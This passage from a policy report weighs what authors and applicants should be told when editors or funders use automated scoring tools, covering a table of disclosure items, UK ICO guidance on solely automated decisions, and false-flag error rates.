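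| Cost of each mistake | Impact | Partly | Judgement |
| Freedom to override | Responsibility | No | Judgement, and law where a human role has to be genuine |
| That software was used | Responsibility | No | Law in some cases |
| At which step | Responsibility | No | Judgement, and law for some public bodies |
| What followed from the output | Rationale | No | Law for some public bodies |
| Who decided | Responsibility | No | Judgement |
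| Published criteria | Rationale | No | Law for some public bodies |
| Data used | Data | No | Law, if the data are personal |
| How to contest | Responsibility | No | Law for solely automated decisions with significant effects |

The law supports the authors' list more than the editors' because data protection and administrative law mainly protect the person subject to a decision. Even for authors, the support is patchy. The ICO and the Alan Turing Institute say in *Part 2* of their guidance that it is good practice, not a statutory code. The ICO has also marked parts of it as under review since Parliament changed the law in 2025.

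The draft guidance on safeguards does interpret binding law, but the ICO explains in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) that these provisions, like Article 22 of the EU's GDPR, apply only to solely automated decisions with significant effects. A British author whose editor treated the score only as advice therefore has no right under them to the notice described above. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on the draft on 29 May and plans a statutory code on AI and automated decisions.

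The arithmetic of false flags is certain, and the Swiss figures show that accuracy can differ greatly between fields, but neither shows that editors will use a flag better if they are told the error rate. The evidence for checkable passages still comes from mazes and other laboratory tasks.

People can reasonably disagree about the items that rest on judgement. The ranking of mistakes is the most contestable, because a funder that tells its checkers it is worse to lose a good proposal than to review a weak one is deliberately influencing their decisions. A funder that is very short of reviewers might rank the two the other way round, and should then publish that choice with the call so that applicants can consider it before they apply.
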